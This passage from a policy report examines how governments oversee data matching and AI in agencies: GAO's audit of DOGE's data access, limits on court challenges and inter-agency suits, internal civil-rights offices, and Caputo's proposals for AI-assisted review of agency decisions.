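Vetoes are also easy to misuse. A tax office that dislikes outside requests can always claim that taxpayers will lose trust, so it should have to publish and defend its estimate. A right of appeal to someone above both agencies also limits the problem, although that person may want the match to go ahead.

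More signatures can also leave nobody responsible, as when ICE and the State Department relied on each other to check the list of foreign students. The agency that runs an AI system should remain responsible for the system's errors, no matter who else signs. FAS, a science policy group, found that agencies and vendors also struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess risks, because the government has added AI rules on top of its ordinary procurement rules. An agency that assesses the risks after signing the contract will find it much harder to walk away.

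Governments could save time by basing the length of a review on the possible harm. The US Act instead exempts matches based on their purpose. In Ortiz's example, a match that only updates student borrowers' addresses needs no agreement because it is not used to decide anyone's benefits. For much the same reason, the Act did not require an agreement when ICE wanted the addresses of people it planned to arrest.

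## Checks after deployment: auditors, courts and internal watchdogs

Once a system is running, reviewers can count its false positives and compare its actual savings with the original estimate. By then the system may have affected thousands of people, so the speed of a review matters nearly as much as the reviewer's powers.

| | National auditor | Court | Internal watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | Its own decision, or a request from the legislature | A lawsuit by someone with an injury | A complaint, or an invitation from the program's staff |
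| What it can see | Most records of any department | Documents that bear on the case | Mostly what the agency shows it |
| What it can order | Nothing | A halt, a reversal or disclosure | Usually nothing |
| How long it takes | Often a year or more | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling | Days, if staff consult it early |

### What an auditor can compare

An audit office can ask two departments about the same program. For its report on Child Benefit, the UK's National Audit Office heard from HMRC, the Home Office and the board that had approved the data sharing.

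Its US counterpart, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), belongs to Congress. Federal law requires it to evaluate the results of government programs on its own initiative, when either house orders it, or when a committee responsible for the program asks. Because results include more than legality, GAO could put ICE's arrests and the IRS's missing tax returns in one report, which neither agency has a reason to do.

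GAO has measured this kind of loss before. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) describes GAO's review of the federal student aid form under President Biden. GAO found that because of errors, 432,000 fewer people applied, mostly prospective students from poorer families. Students who never apply seldom complain, so someone has to look for the missing applications. The Education Department repeatedly delayed giving GAO information, and members of Congress had to intervene.

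Agencies can ignore audit recommendations. In April 2026 GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury bureau that handles federal payments, after finding weak controls on DOGE's access to three payment systems. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others. By September it had not carried them out.

### The audit of DOGE's access to data

From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO audited DOGE teams at six other agencies to find out which computer systems the teams could use and whether they followed the security rules. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), four agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs answered none of its questions about access.

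Three agencies, including the Education Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, supplied some evidence about security. The department produced signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members but ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The bureau showed that four people had finished security training but gave no evidence for the rest of its team.

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes several reasons the agencies gave for holding back. Three cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau complained of an undue burden. The top lawyer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit an agency at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee.

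A ranking member is not a committee, so GAO does not have to accept such a request. But the law lets GAO start a review on its own initiative and does not restrict where the idea comes from. GAO's answer on secrecy is also persuasive, because GAO must keep records as confidential as the agency does and had routinely received this kind of information in earlier audits.

GAO concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance that the data at these agencies had been safe. That is a much weaker finding than misuse by DOGE, which the audit did not show. GAO could be more definite where it had the records, as at the National Labor Relations Board. There it checked request forms and sign-in logs and found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered any of the systems they asked about between mid-April and late July 2025. An audit can therefore also benefit agencies that keep good records.

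Even with full cooperation, GAO would have learned only about access and security, the subjects it asked about. A DOGE team could have followed every rule on passwords and training while cancelling grants that another agency was supposed to support.

Refusals have become more common since President Trump returned to office. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders named the White House budget office and four other agencies as especially uncooperative. In one study of the consumer bureau, analysts had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that GAO still gets what it needs for most of its work. But GAO does not track how many audits run into trouble, so nobody can check what share that is.

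### Who can force an agency to open its files

GAO has a legal right to agency records, but enforcing that right takes time. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, GAO writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond. If the records do not arrive, GAO can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general, the budget director and Congress. It must then wait another 20 days before it can sue.

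The president or the budget director can block the lawsuit during those 20 days by certifying that the record belongs to a category the government may withhold from the public, such as internal deliberations or law enforcement files, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. The rules an agency uses to select suspects may well count as law enforcement files, so this exception could cover many automated enforcement systems. GAO also cannot sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, which would probably rule out a suit over many of the software flaws that agencies keep secret.

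GAO first sued for records in 2002, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Two ranking members had asked for that investigation as well. Judge Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, because the head of GAO had suffered no personal and concrete injury. GAO was convinced the ruling was wrong but did not appeal, since the case would have taken several more years.

In 2017 Congress required judges to recognize GAO's authority to sue. This may not be enough, because Bates based his decision on the Constitution, which Congress cannot amend by statute. A congressional committee would probably have a better chance in court, but it would sue only if its majority wanted the records.

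GAO's leadership is also about to change. Its previous head retired after the 15-year term set by law, and in November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office, to replace him. A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by 1 December, but one Republican senator is keeping it out of a group vote (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, 2026). Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had helped run, and told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’ Trump’s GAO pick vows to oversee*, 2026). If the Senate confirms him, he will have to decide whether to sue his former employer, the budget office.

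### What courts can and cannot hear

Courts, unlike auditors, can stop a system, reverse its decisions and punish officials who disobey. They can also make the government disclose how it reached a decision. In the humanities grants case, the documents that mentioned ChatGPT came out only after a court order.

How quickly a court acts depends mostly on what the plaintiff asks for. Foreign students won emergency orders within weeks, but the ruling on the humanities grants came 13 months after the cancellations. A judge blocked further sharing of tax records in November 2025, more than three months after ICE received the addresses.

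But US federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. To win, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant broke the law, and wasteful or badly coordinated decisions are often legal.

Harm to another agency's work fits these requirements poorly. The groups that sued over the tax records could argue that the IRS had broken its promise of confidentiality, but they could not sue simply because the government might lose billions of dollars. Courts treat that loss as a grievance all taxpayers share. If ICE had met every condition in the tax code, the plaintiffs would probably have lost, no matter how many people had stopped filing returns.

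A textile mill has a similar problem when customs holds its container. The mill may have a claim if customs misses a legal deadline, but a commerce ministry has no claim when exports fall. The mill also has little reason to pay for a lawsuit that would mostly benefit other importers.

### Why agencies seldom sue each other

The agency whose goal suffers would often be the best-informed plaintiff. The IRS, for example, knows more about tax compliance than any charity does. But agencies of one government rarely sue each other.

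One reason is that a lawsuit needs two genuine opponents. In Australia and the UK, most departments are parts of a single legal person, the Commonwealth or the Crown, which cannot sue itself. US courts are somewhat more flexible. In 1949 the Supreme Court let the government challenge an order of the Interstate Commerce Commission because there was a real dispute about railroad charges the government had paid. The commission was independent of the president, which made it easier to see the two sides as opponents.

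Most US agencies also depend on the Justice Department to represent them in court, so in a lawsuit between the IRS and ICE, the attorney general would be responsible for the lawyers on both sides. A 1979 executive order requires agencies whose heads the president can fire at will to bring their legal disputes with each other to the attorney general before going to court. The attorney general can interpret the law, but the job does not include weighing tax revenue against arrests.

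The president can also end the dispute by telling one side to give way, or by dismissing the official who refuses. Congress used to protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal without good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that allowed this protection (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The ruling probably makes suits between agencies even rarer, because officials are unlikely to sue another agency if they can lose their jobs for it.

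A good argument for keeping these disputes out of court is that voters elect a president to choose between goals, and judges have no special knowledge of how to compare arrests with taxes. Leaving the choice to the president works best when the president hears both sides and explains the decision in public. If the two agencies settle the matter in private, voters cannot judge the result.

### Offices that defend a second goal

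A government can also put an office inside an agency to speak for a goal the agency tends to neglect. Schlanger (2014) calls these units "Offices of Goodness" and had run one herself, the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security. Congress often creates them when its members care about a value that is less central to the agency. Presidents have also created them, for various political reasons.

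The staff of these offices advise the agency but don't run its operations. They can therefore object to a system before it is launched, when it is easy to change, though they usually cannot stop it. Schlanger warns against taking their effectiveness for granted and says an agency must deliberately build and maintain their influence and commitment.

These two can conflict. An adviser who objects to everything stops being invited to meetings, but one who wants to keep being invited may begin to see every project as the program's managers do. HMRC's Customer Experience Directorate had the right expertise, but the Child Benefit team never asked it about the letters. A rule requiring the directorate's comments before a launch would have given it some influence without depending on the team's goodwill. Complaints also help, because an office can learn from them about problems that managers have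 not reported.

An internal watchdog depends on its agency's leaders for money and staff. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to dismiss nearly everyone in its civil rights office, along with the staff of two offices that handled complaints about detention and immigration applications. A spokesperson said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the offices would still perform the duties Congress had given them.

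The staff dismissals came less than two weeks before ICE sent the State Department the list that included Akshar Patel, the student with the dismissed speeding case. Even with a full staff, the civil rights office might not have caught the mistake, since ICE ran the matches quickly and without a written plan. But students could have complained to an office inside the department, and its staff could have asked why ICE had kept dismissed cases on the list.

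The department was right that these offices slow enforcement, which is partly what Congress created them to do. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many bad decisions the offices prevent, and closing one removes one of the few sources of evidence about that.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's position is more like an auditor's. It is a separate, five-seat agency that reviews whether counterterrorism programs adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member, too few for the board to open new reviews or issue reports as a body. Two of the removed members sued and won in a trial court in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

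After *Slaughter*, the removed board members have little chance of regaining their seats through the courts. The president could appoint new members, but they would know that he can remove them too. The board would have been well suited to examine the reported use of AI to search students' posts for support of terrorism, because it could ask for secret files that the students' lawyers may never see.

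### Using AI to inspect an agency's reasoning

More disclosure does not help much if nobody can read it all. Caputo gives the example of a US air pollution standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. He argues that governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that this expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to understand.

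Caputo thinks AI could ease this trade-off by making complicated decisions cheaper to examine. A court or a congressional committee could use it to translate technical material, search a large record, and find the assumptions that an agency's conclusion depends on. He proposes three changes to the law:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system behind a decision, documenting its purpose, versions, tests and monitoring.
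- An agency would have to go through a new legal process when it updates a system so much that the update amounts to changing a rule.
- Judges would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

The first change would have been awkward for DOGE, because its staff would have had to write down what they meant by DEI and how they had tested ChatGPT's answers. The second addresses what went wrong with Child Benefit, where HMRC dropped its payroll check after the pilot. But HMRC was using data matching, and it was the staff's procedure that changed, so the second change would have helped only if it covered fixed rules and the human steps around them as well as AI models.

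AI would have been useful in Robodebt too, because a language model could have sorted the tribunal decisions that staff had no time to read and shown that hundreds of them rejected averaging. An official who wanted to know about the problem could then have found it in 2017. But faster reading would not have changed the response of senior officials at the Department of Social Services, who had a law firm's draft advice against the scheme by late 2018 and did not act on it.

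The proposal also assumes that overseers can get the records. GAO's auditors got five signed forms from the Education Department and could read them without help, but they still needed the sixth. In the humanities case, an AI tool that searched the first 27 documents would have found no trace of ChatGPT, because the government had not handed over the others.

A written explanation also may not give the real reason for a decision, as ChatGPT's answer about the Boston Pops tapes showed. If agencies use language models to write their explanations and overseers use similar models to check them, a fluent but empty reason may pass both. Overseers would need the prompts, earlier drafts and error rates as well as the final text. Caputo calls it speculative that AI could eventually verify whether an agency's reasoning is right, and he wants testing and legal safeguards even for the simpler uses.

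The third change raises the question of who sets the standard for the audit. Suppose customs hires auditors to test its targeting model, and they find that it predicts undeclared duty accurately and treats importers fairly. Under Caputo's proposal, a judge would then give more weight to the agency's decisions. But the audit would have measured p and g from the threshold model and left out e, the cost of delay to everyone else, so it could make an incomplete objective harder to challenge. The commerce ministry, or an auditor who answers to parliament, should therefore help decide what the audit measures.

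Agencies also need people to do this work. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, while the government was cutting its staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department technology official, who said at an event that the department no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in every AI task. He would instead limit what the software may do and monitor it continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event wanted to keep people in the loop.

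Caputo responds to the staffing problem by arguing that auditors can test a system once and reuse the results for many of its decisions. That would save much work on a program like Robodebt, where one test of the averaging rule against real payslips would have applied to hundreds of thousands of debts. This approach only works if the auditor can get the payslips and the department has to respond to the result.
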